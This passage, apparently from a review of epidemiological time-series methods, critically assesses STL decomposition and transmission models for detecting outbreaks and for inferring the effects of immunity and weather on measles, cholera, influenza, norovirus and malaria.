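| Patients per day | Outbreak size | Best moving-average rule | Regression | STL | STL with 90 days of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
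| 9 | 1 | 57 | 60 | 71 | 66 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 57 | 70 | 73 | 83 |
| 9 | 2 | 72 | 88 | 89 | 93 |
| 17 | 1 | 56 | 65 | 80 | 82 |
| 17 | 1.5 | 75 | 81 | 90 | 89 |
| 17 | 2 | 84 | 91 | 95 | 91 |
| 24 | 1 | 62 | 58 | 73 | 70 |
| 24 | 1.5 | 74 | 76 | 83 | 81 |
| 24 | 2 | 80 | 84 | 87 | 87 |

STL was 1 to 15 percentage points better than the regression, with the largest gains for small outbreaks. The regression assumed the same seasonal pattern every year and made it jump at the start of each month, so its baseline was often wrong. The moving-average rules used only seven recent days, which made their baselines noisy, and they ignored the day of the week. STL detected outbreaks after 5 to 7 days on average. One moving-average rule was usually faster, but it missed many more outbreaks. STL did about as well with only 90 days of data, which makes it useful for new surveillance systems.

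A 3% false alarm rate means about 11 false alarms a year at each hospital. If any alarm in the 14 days counted as a detection, a rule that raised alarms at random on 3% of days would detect about 35% of outbreaks. The lowest STL sensitivity, 71%, is well above that, but the improvement over chance is smaller than 71% alone suggests. Hafen and colleagues tested only one outbreak shape, and they advise against using the method for counts near zero. With a 90-day seasonal window, an outbreak that grew over several months would be much harder to find.

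In *PrepCare*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) used STL on monthly data in an alert system meant to help hospitals plan nursing shifts and supplies without overwhelming staff with alerts. They ranked 47 notifiable diseases in China and monitored the top 15. For each disease, they applied STL to log(1 + cases), used 24 months to set an alert threshold, and monitored the next 12. The system issued an alert when a positive residual, scaled by the typical size of residuals for that disease, exceeded roughly 95% of the values from the first 24 months.

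The STL system issued 5 alerts in 180 disease-months, compared with 28 from a threshold on raw counts and 22 from a rule that compared each month with the same month a year earlier. Zhu and colleagues report a precision of 100% for STL, 39% for the raw-count threshold and 32% for the year-earlier rule. They counted an alert as correct if it fell in one of the three months with the most extreme STL residuals for that disease. STL alerts are large STL residuals by definition, so a high score was almost guaranteed. They acknowledge that the measure favours STL alerts and do not claim that their method is better in general.

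The low number of alerts helps busy nurses, but it doesn't show that the alerts were right. A threshold that 5% of normal months exceed would produce about 9 alerts in 180 months by chance. The 24 months contain each calendar month only twice and include China's exit from zero-COVID, so they are a weak guide to a normal year. Zhu and colleagues mention under-reporting and changes in disease coding as threats. They present alerts for dengue in September 2024 and tuberculosis in December 2024 as plausible examples, not validation. To measure how often the alerts are correct, someone would have to compare them with outbreaks that hospitals or laboratories had confirmed independently.

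## Can the residual reveal changes in immunity?

An analyst who suspects that weather affected the residual for April 2016 can compare it with that month's temperature. Few places have a similar record of immunity. Immunity also depends on the case counts themselves, because each epidemic leaves fewer people susceptible and so reduces later cases.

This feedback spreads the effect of immunity over all three parts of a decomposition. The number of susceptible people falls during each epidemic season and rises again afterwards, and this yearly pattern enters the seasonal component. Differences between years in the number of susceptible people go into the residual or, if the trend is flexible, partly into the trend. A lasting change in births or vaccination shifts the trend and can also alter the seasonal pattern.

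### Two winters with the same weather

The transmission rate in the basic equation is also called the basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of people one case would infect if everyone were susceptible.

Suppose R0 is 1.8 in two winters with identical weather and school terms. If 60% of people are susceptible in the first winter, each generation has 1.8 × 0.6 = 1.08 times as many cases as the one before. If 50% are susceptible in the second, the factor is 0.90. If both winters start with 100 cases, after ten generations the first has 216 cases and the second has 35, about a sixfold difference. The larger outbreak has infected only about 1,600 people by then, so in a city of a million the susceptible share has hardly changed.

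If that outbreak runs its full course, standard epidemic theory predicts that about 51% of people will still be susceptible when it ends. Cases can't grow again until that share exceeds 1/1.8, or 55.6%. The bad winter therefore helps cause a mild one the next year, unless the share recovers quickly.

Suppose these bad and mild winters alternate around a flat trend. A decomposition of the logs puts the seasonal value halfway between them, so the residual factor is about 2.5 in the bad winters and 0.4 in the mild ones. But a 20% higher transmission rate with only 50% susceptible also gives growth of 1.08 and the same 216 cases. An analyst can't tell the two explanations apart from the size of the residual, and would need other evidence, such as the number of cases in earlier years or a survey of antibodies in people's blood.

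### Measles epidemics under a fixed school calendar

Fine and Clarkson found in *Measles in England and Wales--I* (1982) that the measles transmission rate followed a similar yearly pattern in major and minor epidemic years. It rose at the start of each of the three school terms and fell during holidays.

Measles epidemics could differ greatly from year to year under the same seasonal pattern because the supply of susceptible people changed. Bjørnstad, Finkenstädt and Grenfell (2002), in *Dynamics of Measles Epidemics*, analysed 60 cities and towns from 1944 to 1966, before mass vaccination. The susceptible share of the population typically moved between 2.1% and 4.2% over an epidemic cycle. Epidemic growth is proportional to that share, so this change alone made growth vary about twofold. Transmission also varied about twofold with the seasons, from 66% of its yearly mean in late August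 to 131% in late December, although delayed reports make the December figure less reliable.

At a birth rate of 1.6% a year, within the British range at the time, births alone would need about 16 months to raise the susceptible share from 2.1% to 4.2%. A major epidemic therefore tends to leave too few susceptibles for another the following year.

A higher birth rate can shorten the time between measles epidemics. Earn, Rohani and colleagues (2000), in *A Simple Model for Complex Dynamical Transitions in Epidemics*, found that changes in births and vaccination could account for the main changes in measles cycles in four large cities. London had a two-year cycle from 1950 to 1968, but roughly annual epidemics in the years just before, when the birth rate was much higher. Liverpool's birth rate stayed high until 1968, and its epidemics stayed roughly annual.

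With m = 12, the seasonal component would capture most of Liverpool's cycle, while London's would leave residuals that change sign from year to year. Someone comparing the two decompositions might conclude that London had an extra driver, or that something new began to affect measles there in 1950. The model of Earn and colleagues reproduces the difference using the same school terms for both cities and changing only the number of births.

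Their model also shows why births and vaccination can be treated as one quantity. Suppose a share p of newborns is immune through vaccination. Dividing the numbers of susceptible and infected people by 1 − p gives the equations for an unvaccinated population, but with the mean transmission rate multiplied by 1 − p. Vaccinating 60% of newborns therefore has the same effect on the rhythm of epidemics as cutting transmission by 60%. At London's vaccination levels, the model enters a range where cycles of several lengths are possible and chance can shift the epidemic from one to another. Earn and colleagues suggest that this explains the irregular epidemics after 1968.

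### A large season can have a small cause

Influenza raises a related problem, because its winter peak may be far larger than the seasonal change in transmission behind it. Immunity to influenza fades as the virus evolves, so the pool of susceptibles refills after each epidemic. Left alone, the resulting swings in cases die out, but they have a natural period, which Dushoff, Plotkin and colleagues (2004), in *Dynamical resonance can account for seasonality of influenza epidemics*, approximate as

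natural period = 2π√(DL / (R0 − 1))

D is the average time a person stays infectious and L is the average duration of immunity, both in years. If the natural period is close to one year, a small yearly change in transmission repeatedly reinforces the epidemic's own cycle, an effect called resonance.

Dushoff and colleagues simulated a population of 500,000 in which R0 stayed within 4% of 10. If incidence moved to the equilibrium level for each value of R0, it would vary by less than 1%. With an infectious period of about a week and four years of immunity, the natural period was 0.59 years, and the seasonal swings were much smaller than those of real influenza. With an infectious period of nine days and eight years of immunity, the natural period was 0.94 years, and incidence was at least three times as high in winter as in summer.

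They also drew D at random from 6 to 10 days, L from 4 to 8 years, and R0 from 4 to 16, ranges they considered plausible. In 21% of the combinations, the winter peak was more than five times the summer low, although transmission varied by only 4% either side of its mean. A seasonal cause that small might be impossible to measure directly.

Resonance could explain influenza's winter peak, but this depends heavily on R0. With an R0 of 1.8, an infectious period of eight days and six years of immunity, the formula gives a natural period of about 2.5 years, which is too long for this kind of yearly resonance. Whether or not resonance occurs, the size of a seasonal component does not measure the strength of its cause. Two cities could have the same change in transmission every winter but very different seasonal components if their populations differ in immunity.

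### Cholera deaths in Dhaka

If immunity distorts the residual, one solution is to include it in the model and look at what remains. Koelle and Pascual (2004), in *Disentangling Extrinsic from Intrinsic Factors in Disease Dynamics*, did this for cholera, a diarrhoeal disease whose bacterium also lives in rivers and estuaries. They extended the basic transmission equation to

I(t + 1) = b(t) × c(t) × I(t)^α × [S(t)/N(t)]^γ × e(t)

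I(t) is the number of infected people in month t, S(t) is the number of susceptible people, and N(t) is the population. The transmission rate is the product of a long-term part, b(t), and a seasonal part, c(t), which repeats every year. The powers α and γ allow for uneven mixing between people, and e(t) is random noise.

Taking logs gives a sum:

log I(t + 1) = log b(t) + log c(t) + α log I(t) + γ log[S(t)/N(t)] + log e(t)

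The trend, season and residual in this equation describe transmission, whereas in an additive decomposition of the logs they describe cases. The equation also has separate terms for current infections and susceptibles.

The model calculates susceptibles from past infections:

S(t) = N(t) − [k(0)I(t) + k(1)I(t − 1) + k(2)I(t − 2) + …]

Here k(i) is the share of people infected i months ago who are still alive and immune. If k(24) is 0.8, an outbreak of 10,000 infections two years ago still keeps 8,000 people out of the susceptible pool. Koelle and Pascual required k to fall with time since infection but estimated how fast it falls from the data.

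They estimated everything except b(t) by regression, repeating the calculation to improve the immunity curve. Then they smoothed the regression residuals over time to get the long-term transmission rate. STL smooths a seasonally adjusted series in much the same way to get a trend. Without the immunity term, though, the smoothed residuals would mix changes in transmission with changes in the number of susceptibles.

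A test of the method used 60 years of artificial monthly data with known immunity and transmission. The method recovered the immunity curve, the seasonal pattern and the main long-term swings in transmission. It estimated α at 0.87, close to the true 0.90, but put γ at 0.65 when the true value was 0.95. In other simulations, the remaining estimates depended only weakly on γ. The artificial data came from the same equations as the fitted model, so the test could not show how the method performs when those equations are wrong.

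Koelle and Pascual then applied the method to monthly cholera deaths in Dhaka from 1892 to 1940. Deaths can stand in for infections if the ratio between them stays constant. The deaths had a yearly pattern and cycles of about two, four and eight years. Rainfall had weak two-year and four-year cycles but no eight-year cycle.

The estimated immunity declined to zero over about nine years. Long-term transmission fell until around 1922 and then levelled off, with no clear multi-year swings. The remaining residuals had no significant autocorrelation and no significant correlation with rainfall or with several measures of El Niño, the periodic Pacific warming that affects weather in much of the world.

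In Koelle and Pascual's fitted model, random shocks to transmission sustained the eight-year cycle, because each shock changed the number of immune people for years afterwards. Without noise, the multi-year cycles soon disappeared and only a yearly pattern remained. Adding similar noise only to the recorded deaths did not produce the cycles. A decomposition with a flexible trend would show an eight-year wave, and an analyst might then search for a matching climate cycle that did not exist.

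The model explained 82% of the variance in log deaths one month ahead, but only about 63% by four months ahead. The method also needs a series much longer than the duration of immunity, with enough variation between years to separate the effects of immunity from those of transmission. It works poorly when infections are so rare that nearly everyone remains susceptible.

### High transmission with few cases

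The method revealed more in Matlab, a rural area of Bangladesh with monthly records of cholera cases from 1966 to 2002. In *Refractory periods and climate forcing in cholera dynamics*, Koelle, Rodó and colleagues (2005) studied El Tor, the main type of cholera there, and allowed for immunity from an older type, Classical. This time, they found multi-year swings in long-term transmission.

Transmission was high for much of 1982 to 1987, but there were few El Tor cases. Large outbreaks in the preceding years, including a Classical outbreak in 1982–83, had left few people susceptible. Koelle and colleagues call such a stretch a refractory period. In 1993–95, transmission was only moderately high, but cases reached one of their highest levels after the number of susceptible people had grown between 1988 and 1992.

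A residual based on cases alone would be misleading in both periods, because it could be small when conditions strongly favoured cholera and large when they favoured it only moderately. *Empirical dynamic modeling reveals ecological drivers of dengue dynamics* (Nova, Deyle and colleagues, 2019) found a similar interaction in San Juan, Puerto Rico, using a different method. The estimated number of susceptible people was the strongest driver of dengue, and climate became important only when that number was high enough.

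### Infections that nobody counted

The cholera results depend on the number of infections assumed for each recorded case or death. Koelle and Pascual estimated one death for every 72 infections in Dhaka, including infections without symptoms. In *Inapparent infections and cholera dynamics* (2008), King, Ionides and colleagues analysed deaths in 26 districts of Bengal, including Dhaka, between 1891 and 1940. Their main model implied one death for about every 250 infections, and immunity that lasted weeks or months. For Dhaka, the 95% interval for the duration of immunity was 2 to 12 weeks, while the earlier estimate was nine years.

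A hypothetical outbreak shows why these two estimates are connected. Suppose 4,000 people die in a district of three million. At one death per 72 infections, 288,000 people caught cholera, or about 10% of the population. At one per 250, a million did, or about a third. If a third of the population stayed immune for years, the district would soon run out of susceptible people, yet Bengal could have sizeable epidemics twice a year. With so many unseen infections, immunity has to fade quickly to be consistent with the deaths.

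Epidemics also end for different reasons in the two models. With long immunity and fewer infections, an epidemic ends because transmission falls with the season, while with short immunity and many infections, it ends because it has temporarily run out of susceptible people. Death counts rise and fall in both cases, so the same downturn could be due mostly to weather or mostly to immunity.

King and colleagues' model fitted much better than Koelle and Pascual's, by at least 58 points on a version of the Akaike information criterion. This is strong evidence against the earlier model as a whole, but it does not settle how long immunity lasts. King and colleagues also fitted a second model, in which some exposures cause severe, contagious cholera and the rest only give brief immunity. Its estimated death rate was 34% of contagious cases, compared with 0.4% of all infections in their main model.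 Neither model fitted clearly better across the districts. In both, most exposures gave only short-lived immunity. In the second model, this immunity lasted about ten weeks on average, but immunity after severe cases lasted about a year and a half.

Field studies in Bangladesh seem to support longer protection. Koelle and Pascual cite one that found 3 repeat infections over nine years, compared with the 29 expected without immunity. King and colleagues reply that studies of cholera patients follow the most severe cases and provide little evidence about people with mild infections. They propose testing healthy people for the bacterium or for antibodies in their stools, which would measure unseen infections directly.

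Koelle and Pascual reported that when their method failed in simulations, the results were never biologically plausible, so a user would notice. Their estimate of nine years of immunity was plausible and agreed with field studies, but it may still have been far too long for most infections. Their simulations could not reveal this kind of error.

### A residual that does track susceptibles

Immunity is easier to infer for measles than for cholera because one infection gives lifelong immunity and, before vaccination, nearly every child caught measles. Finkenstädt and Grenfell (2000) used these facts in *Time series modelling of childhood diseases* to reconstruct the number of susceptible people from births and reported cases. Their method is the basis of the time-series susceptible-infected-recovered (TSIR) model, which Becker and Grenfell's software fits.

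Births add susceptibles and infections remove them. Let ρ be the share of infections that doctors report, and let Z(t) be the number of susceptibles above or below its long-run mean. Adding up all births and reported cases since the start gives

cumulative births = (cumulative reported cases)/ρ + Z(t) − Z(0)

Z(0) is a constant, so this equation describes a straight line with slope 1/ρ. We can therefore regress cumulative births on cumulative reported cases, estimate the reporting share from the slope, and use the residual as an estimate of Z(t). The residual rises when more children are born than catch measles, and falls during a large epidemic.

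In a hypothetical town with 2,600 births a year, doctors report half of all measles cases. Reported cases alternate between 400 in quiet years and 2,200 in epidemic years.

| End of year | Cumulative births | Cumulative reported cases | Cumulative infections | Change in susceptibles since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (quiet) | 2,600 | 400 | 800 | +1,800 |
| 2 (epidemic) | 5,200 | 2,600 | 5,200 | 0 |
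| 3 (quiet) | 7,800 | 3,000 | 6,000 | +1,800 |
| 4 (epidemic) | 10,400 | 5,200 | 10,400 | 0 |

The last column is high before each epidemic and low after it, as expected. But the analyst does not know what share of cases doctors report, and four years are too few to estimate it well. A regression on these four points has a slope of 1.66, which implies that doctors report 60% of cases. With twenty years of the same pattern, the slope is 1.98 and the estimated share is 50.4%, very close to the true value.

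The residual gives only departures from the mean number of susceptibles, so the mean must be estimated from the transmission equation. Bjørnstad and colleagues tried different values for the mean and kept the one that best predicted each two-week count from the previous one. They estimated that 3.2% of people were susceptible on average and that doctors reported about 52% of cases. Other methods generally give a higher susceptible share, so the estimated changes over time are more reliable than the estimated average.

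In *Measles*, Bjørnstad (2005) reports that the fitted model reproduced more than twenty years of measles epidemics from conditions at the start of 1944. This is impressive for a run of about 500 generations of infection, but it was not a true forecast, because the model's parameters came from the same data and Bjørnstad had slightly adjusted the starting conditions.

### What makes that residual interpretable

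The residual from susceptible reconstruction has a specific meaning, unlike a decomposition residual, because it comes from a balance of people entering and leaving the susceptible population. The reconstruction also uses births, which officials record separately from disease cases.

That meaning holds only under certain conditions. According to *Rubella metapopulation dynamics and importance of spatial coupling*, reporting must be stable and everyone must eventually be infected. Becker and Grenfell say the series should cover 10 to 20 years and the time step should match how long a person stays infectious. Large movements of people into or out of a town would also upset the balance.

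Reporting rates often change. *Algorithmic discovery of dynamic models from infectious disease data* notes that they vary by disease, place and period, and that the blood-test data needed to estimate them are scarce. If doctors in the invented town began reporting 60% of cases instead of 50%, an analyst who still doubled the reported number would count 20% too many infections. The reconstructed pool would then shrink year after year even if the real one had not changed.

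Bjørnstad and colleagues allowed for gradual changes by fitting the line locally, so that its slope could vary over time. This brings back the problem of choosing a trend window. If the slope can change within a year or two, it will follow the epidemics, and part of the real change in susceptibles will look like a change in reporting. Bjørnstad and colleagues chose the window's width by cross-validation.

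Vaccination causes a less obvious error. Analysts usually subtract vaccinated children from births, but some of those children catch measles before they are old enough to be vaccinated. The calculation then removes them from the susceptible pool twice. In simulations with 90% vaccination coverage in which 20% of infections were reported, *Bias in the estimated reporting fraction due to vaccination* found that the estimated share was 27.8%. The estimated number of infections was 23% too low on average. A correction removed most of the error, but it requires the ages of the cases. The estimates of seasonal transmission were unaffected.

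Cholera does not meet these conditions, because people become susceptible again as their immunity fades. Births are therefore only one source of susceptible people, and Koelle and Pascual had to estimate the other. Influenza has the same problem, and new strains make it worse.

Even for measles, the number of susceptible people does not fully explain the course of epidemics. In *Time Series Analysis via Mechanistic Models*, Bretó, He and colleagues (2009) fitted a model with births, school terms and susceptibles to London's epidemics from 1948 to 1964. When they also let transmission vary randomly, the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, rose from −2662.0 to −2504.9, a very large improvement. They describe such variation as "more readily detected than scientifically explained". It could reflect weather, another missing cause, or equations that are too simple.

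Researchers have since used reconstruction to look for such causes. *Epidemic dynamics of respiratory syncytial virus in current and future climates* estimates the number of susceptible people in each location, uses it to calculate the transmission rate, and regresses that rate on climate. *Identifying climatic drivers of respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) seasonality in Antananarivo, Madagascar* also applies the TSIR model to RSV. People can catch RSV more than once, so births and cases balance less exactly than they do for measles. But because the outcome of the regression is the transmission rate, a shortage of susceptible people need not be mistaken for the effect of unfavourable weather.

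## Can the residual reveal the effect of weather?

To look for an effect of weather, an analyst can remove the trend and season from both the case data and the weather data, then compare the residuals. For an infectious disease, this often gives the right direction of the effect but a poor estimate of its size, because weather acts on transmission, whereas the data are reported cases.

### From weather to reported cases

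Barrero Guevara, Kramer and colleagues (2024), in *Causal inference concepts can guide research into the effects of climate*, draw the path as a causal diagram, in which each arrow leads from a cause to its effect. In simplified form, it is

weather → transmission rate → new infections → reported cases

New infections also depend on how many people are infectious and how many are susceptible, and surveillance rarely measures either number.

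Weather affects case counts after a delay. *Host, Weather and Virological Factors Drive Norovirus Epidemiology* (Lopman, Armstrong and colleagues, 2009) gives two reasons: it takes days for an infected person to fall ill and for a specimen to reach a laboratory, and each extra infection can cause others for many generations. The delay also depends on what the data count, since deaths would respond later than medical visits. *How do El Niño Southern Oscillation (ENSO) and local meteorological factors affect the incidence of influenza in New York State* found that medical visits for influenza rose about 8 days after a drop in absolute humidity, the amount of water vapour in the air.

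Suppose a disease causes 100 cases a week and each case infects one other person. One dry week raises transmission by 20%, so the next week has 120 cases. The weather then returns to normal and each case again infects one other person, so cases stay at 120 until susceptible people run short or something else changes. The 20 extra weekly cases therefore appear after the dry week, when the weather is normal. A decomposition would also assign part of this lasting excess to the trend.

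Over several years, the connection can become even harder to recognise. Barrero Guevara and colleagues simulated three infections in Lübeck, Germany, keeping the weather and its effect on transmission the same and changing only the basic reproduction number, R0. With an R0 of 2.5, epidemics came every winter, and the correlation between incidence and the seasonal transmission rate was 0.63. With an R0 of 1.25, epidemics came every two years and the correlation was 0.07. With an R0 of 5, there were two epidemics a year.

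Weather variables also affect each other. Relative humidity is the amount of water vapour in the air as a percentage of the maximum the air can hold. Warm air can hold more water, so a rise in temperature lowers relative humidity. In the same model, higher temperature and higher relative humidity both reduce transmission, so warming has two opposing effects. In Lübeck, warmer weather reduced transmission overall. In Pasto, Colombia, where temperature varies little and humidity varies more, warmer weather increased transmission because the drop in relative humidity had a larger effect than the rise in temperature.

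### Why two winter peaks prove little

If two series are smooth yearly waves with peaks k months apart, their correlation is cos(30° × k). Peaks one month apart give a correlation of 0.87, whether or not the series have anything to do with each other.

In *Pathogen seasonality and links with weather in England and Wales* (2018), Cherrie, Nichols and colleagues decomposed 277 series of laboratory reports and found a seasonal component in 91. They then compared the monthly counts for these 91, without removing the seasonal component, with 14 weather variables. The correlation was 0.69 between respiratory syncytial virus and days of air frost, 0.54 between parvovirus B19 and sunshine, and 0.53 between rubella and lying snow. Each of the 14 variables was the best match for at least one pathogen. Cherrie and colleagues meant these results to help choose pathogens for further study, which is a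 reasonable use, but the correlations do not show that the weather affects transmission.

*The calendar of epidemics* points out that seasonal variables all covary, and suggests looking at unusual years instead. If dry air promotes influenza, the epidemic should come earlier in a year with an unusually dry November, and school terms can't explain the difference if they start on the same dates every year.

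### Unusually dry air before influenza

*Absolute humidity modulates influenza survival, transmission, and seasonality* (2009) reanalysed earlier laboratory experiments and found that absolute humidity explained 50% of the variation in influenza transmission and 90% of the variation in virus survival. Relative humidity explained only 12% and 36%, respectively.

Shaman, Pitzer and colleagues (2010), in *Absolute Humidity and the Seasonal Onset of Influenza*, looked for the same effect in the US population. They used 30 winters of data from the 48 contiguous states and the District of Columbia, or 1,470 local winters. They counted an epidemic as starting once excess deaths from pneumonia and influenza had stayed above a threshold, such as 0.01 per 100,000 people per day, for two weeks. Depending on the threshold, they found between 1,181 and 1,420 epidemics. For each epidemic, they calculated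 how far absolute humidity departed from its 31-year average for the same day of the year.

The air was typically drier than normal from about four weeks before onset, with the largest departure 17 days before. This pattern was very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.0005), but the effect was small. Between 55% and 60% of epidemics followed four weeks of drier air than normal, compared with the 50% expected by chance. With a threshold of 0.01, the air in those weeks held on average only 0.12 grams less water per kilogram than normal. Neighbouring states also share weather and infect each other, so the roughly 1,400 epidemics provide less evidence than the same number of independent epidemics would.

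Using anomalies helped rule out one explanation. Some researchers had proposed that weak winter sunlight promotes influenza by lowering people's vitamin D. If so, epidemics should follow unusually dark weeks, but they tended to follow unusually sunny ones. Shaman and colleagues suggest that cold, dry air masses from the north bring clear skies, so the sunshine accompanies the real cause.

Temperature was harder to rule out, because the dry air masses were also cold, and the weeks before onset were about 0.2°C colder than normal. Shaman and colleagues favoured humidity for reasons outside the anomaly analysis. Laboratory results supported it, and heating keeps indoor temperatures fairly steady in winter.

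They also built a transmission model in which daily humidity changed R0, and it reproduced the average yearly cycle of influenza deaths in most states. This is weaker evidence than the anomalies, because other seasonal causes can also produce a winter peak. A version of the model driven only by the school calendar produced one, though it fitted less well and required school terms to change transmission by 40 to 90%, compared with an earlier estimate of about 25%.

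Later results are mixed. *Human mobility and the spatial transmission of influenza in the United States* found that absolute humidity was not an important driver of spread between cities, but it did not examine how humidity affects an epidemic within a city. Seven of the eight epidemics it studied probably began in the South, several of them in humid areas. *Global environmental drivers of influenza* used convergent cross mapping, a test for causality that does not rely on correlation, and concluded that absolute humidity drives influenza worldwide. *Ozone as an environmental driver of influenza* applied the same test to US states from 2010 to 2015 and did not detect an effect of humidity, although two other methods did.

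### Norovirus in England and Wales

Lopman and colleagues studied norovirus, a common cause of vomiting and diarrhoea, using 35,210 laboratory reports from 1993 to 2006. Their regression of daily counts included a long-term trend, a flexible yearly pattern of seven pairs of sine and cosine terms, and the counts from the previous 21 days. The estimated weather effects were therefore based mostly on departures from the usual seasonal pattern.

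A temperature 1°C higher over the previous seven weeks was associated with 15% fewer reports, and relative humidity one percentage point higher over the previous five weeks was associated with 2% fewer. The regression also accounted for immunity, using the size of the previous year's epidemic relative to the three years before it. Reports were 6.6% lower after an epidemic 25% larger than normal, and 16% higher in years with a new variant of the virus.

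Lopman and colleagues tested whether norovirus reports were related to the temperature in the days *after* them, a check that works for any residual analysis. Future weather can't cause past infections, so a relationship would have meant that some seasonal pattern remained in the data. They found no relationship. The temperature effect also had the same direction in all ten regions and was significant in nine.

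This is good evidence that cold weather increases norovirus reports, but the size of the effect is less certain. Lopman and colleagues calculate that a fall from 16.8°C to 5.0°C raises reports sevenfold, and attribute 60% of cases to temperature. Both figures take an effect estimated from departures from the seasonal pattern and apply it to the whole difference between warm and cold months. The immunity measure is also crude, because it stays constant within each year even though they say immunity to the same type lasts roughly six months. National surveillance also records only about one in 300 to 1,500 community cases.

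### Monsoon rain or immunity?

*Forcing Versus Feedback* (Laneri, Bhadra and colleagues, 2010) compares weather and immunity more directly, using malaria in the deserts of northwest India. It covers about twenty years of monthly cases in Kutch and Barmer, districts where some epidemics are many times larger than others, and fits the same transmission model with and without rainfall.

In Kutch, adding rainfall to the model clearly improved the fit, raising the log-likelihood from −1275.0 to −1265.0. Without rainfall, the model could explain the differences between years only by immunity. It estimated that immunity lasted 8.6 years and produced cycles of about five years that matched the data poorly. With rainfall, the estimated duration of immunity was about two months, and simulations of the whole twenty years followed the real epidemics closely. Leaving out the weather had made immunity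 look far more important than it probably was. An analyst who searches for a climate cycle behind the eight-year wave of cholera in Dhaka risks the opposite mistake of overstating the role of climate.

The answer for Kutch is still uncertain. With rainfall included, immunity lasting about five years fitted almost as well as a shorter duration, with a log-likelihood of −1266.8. Laneri and colleagues preferred the shorter duration partly because it reproduced the timing of epidemics better. A version with a more realistic description of malaria immunity also fitted better with rainfall than without. Using information available in August, this version identified four of the five epidemic seasons in Kutch, with two false alarms.

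Rain probably stands out here because mosquitoes in a desert depend on it and because malaria is too intermittent for people to build up much immunity. But a simple regression of residual cases on residual rainfall would describe the effect badly. Cases hardly responded until five-month rainfall exceeded about 200 mm, so an extra 50 mm matters much more in a wet year than in a very dry one.

The effect of weather can also change direction during the year. *Temporal correlation between malaria and rainfall in Sri Lanka* found that rain strongly reduced malaria in the southwest between February and June, while elsewhere it often increased malaria between April and September. Opposite effects in different seasons can cancel when an analysis uses one coefficient for the whole year, so a coefficient near zero does not show that rain is unimportant.

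### A simulation with known weather effects

The true effect of weather is unknown in real data, so nobody can tell how wrong an estimate is. *The pitfalls of incidence-based time series regression* (Gemo, Barrero Guevara and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated epidemics with a known weather effect. The simulations combine real temperature and relative humidity from Rio de Janeiro, Dubai, Rome and Toronto with fifty invented pathogens, which differ in how long immunity lasts (1 to 20 years) and in the average age at first infection (1 to 10 years). Each pathogen has 100 ten-year series of weekly cases in each city, for a total of 20,000 series.

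In the main version, each extra degree and each extra percentage point of relative humidity reduced transmission by about 4%. Gemo and colleagues chose this value to match the seasonal change in transmission that an earlier study had estimated for respiratory syncytial virus in Finland. On average, half of all cases were reported, with random variation from week to week.

They then estimated the weather effects with a common type of flexible regression. Its predictors were the two weather variables, the log of the previous week's reported cases as a proxy for current infections, and a smooth function of time as a proxy for changes in susceptibles. A control regression replaced these proxies with the true numbers of infected and susceptible people. The table gives errors as a percentage of the true effect. Power is the share of series in which the regression found the correct direction of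 the effect with 95% confidence.

| Measure | Temperature | Relative humidity | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 32% (Toronto) to 57% (Rio) | 15% (Rome) to 31% (Rio) | About 10%, but 17% in Rio |
| Average standard error | 29% (Rome) to 68% (Rio) | 11% (Rome) to 20% (Rio) | About 10%, but 21% in Rio |
| Power | 78% (Toronto) to 35% (Rio) | 100% (Dubai and Rome) to 93% (Rio) | 100% |

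The control shows that the weather effects could be recovered from these series, and that most of the difficulty came from not knowing the numbers of infected and susceptible people. The regression nearly always found the direction of the humidity effect, but in Rio it found the direction of the temperature effect only about a third of the time.

Gemo and colleagues call the average error a bias, but it measures the distance from the true value in either direction, so it includes ordinary imprecision. An unbiased estimate with normally distributed errors has an average error of about 0.8 standard errors. For temperature in Rio, that would be 54%, close to the observed 57%. The main problem there is probably that temperature varies too little to give a precise estimate, which the analyst could see from the wide confidence interval. For humidity in Rio, a standard error of 20% implies an average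 error of 16%, but the actual figure was 31%. This is more serious, because the interval would look reassuringly narrow but miss the true value too often.

Noise in the reported counts made the estimates worse. In the main version, the noise had a standard deviation of about 32% of the expected count when counts were large, compared with a 4% effect for each degree of temperature. Increasing the noise to about 40% raised the average error by 8 percentage points for temperature and 6 for humidity. The noise in the main version was lower than every estimate for real diseases that Gemo and colleagues collected from transmission models. Adding school terms made little difference on average but increased the error for some pathogens.

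The results became much worse when weather affected transmission both in the same week and a week later, with average errors ranging from 18% to 224%. Gemo and colleagues tested this only in Toronto, where the regression had previously done best, and gave the regression the correct delays. This matters because researchers often study delayed weather effects. *Broad Applications of Distributed Lag Non‐Linear Model in Public Health*, a review of a regression method designed for such effects, covers 71 studies of infectious diseases. Gemo and colleagues did not test that method.

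The simulation made regression easier in other ways. Every infection took exactly one week to produce the next, only two weather variables mattered, and their effects were linear on the log scale. But the simulation tested only one way to represent susceptibles, and a better one might reduce the errors. Gemo and colleagues found no clear relationship between the size of the error and the characteristics of the pathogen, so an analyst can't use those characteristics to judge whether a particular disease is safe to study this way.

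### Why the problem also affects STL residuals

Gemo and colleagues tested regressions with a smooth function of time, not residuals from STL, so their percentages do not apply directly to an STL analysis. However, unobserved susceptibles are also a problem for STL. The seasonal component and the trend absorb only the regular and slow changes in the number of susceptibles, so part of a rapid fall during an unusually large epidemic stays in the residual, as it does in their regressions.

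This leftover part depends on earlier weather, so it is not just harmless noise. A dry spell increases infections, which leaves fewer susceptible people and reduces cases some weeks later. If the dry weather continues, the analyst sees dry air together with falling cases and may underestimate the effect of dry air or even get its direction wrong. A plain regression of STL residuals on weather anomalies also lacks the term for current infections that Gemo and colleagues included in their regression, so there is little reason to expect it to do better than theirs.

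### Adjusting for contagion and immunity

Imai and colleagues propose changes that keep the convenience of regression. To allow for contagion, they add the log of the previous week's count. In the earlier example of a dry week, the model then compares 120 cases with the previous week's 100, so it counts the increase once and shows no further effect in the later weeks at 120. To allow for immunity, they add the number of cases over a past period whose length depends on how long immunity lasts.

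They tried these changes on ten years of weekly influenza in Tokyo.

| Regression | Change in cases per extra °C | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with season and year | −5.8% | −10.9% to −0.5% |
| With the previous week's count | −5.5% | −7.5% to −3.4% |
| With the previous week's count and cases so far that season | −6.7% | −8.7% to −4.6% |
| With the previous week's count, using only weeks up to onset | −5.7% | −12.0% to +1.0% |

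All four estimates have the same direction and a similar size, which is encouraging. The immunity term also behaved as expected, predicting 55% fewer cases at its highest value. But regressions that share a flaw can give similar estimates, and the true effect in Tokyo is unknown. For cholera in Dhaka, the immunity term changed little because it overlapped with the terms for the long-term trend.

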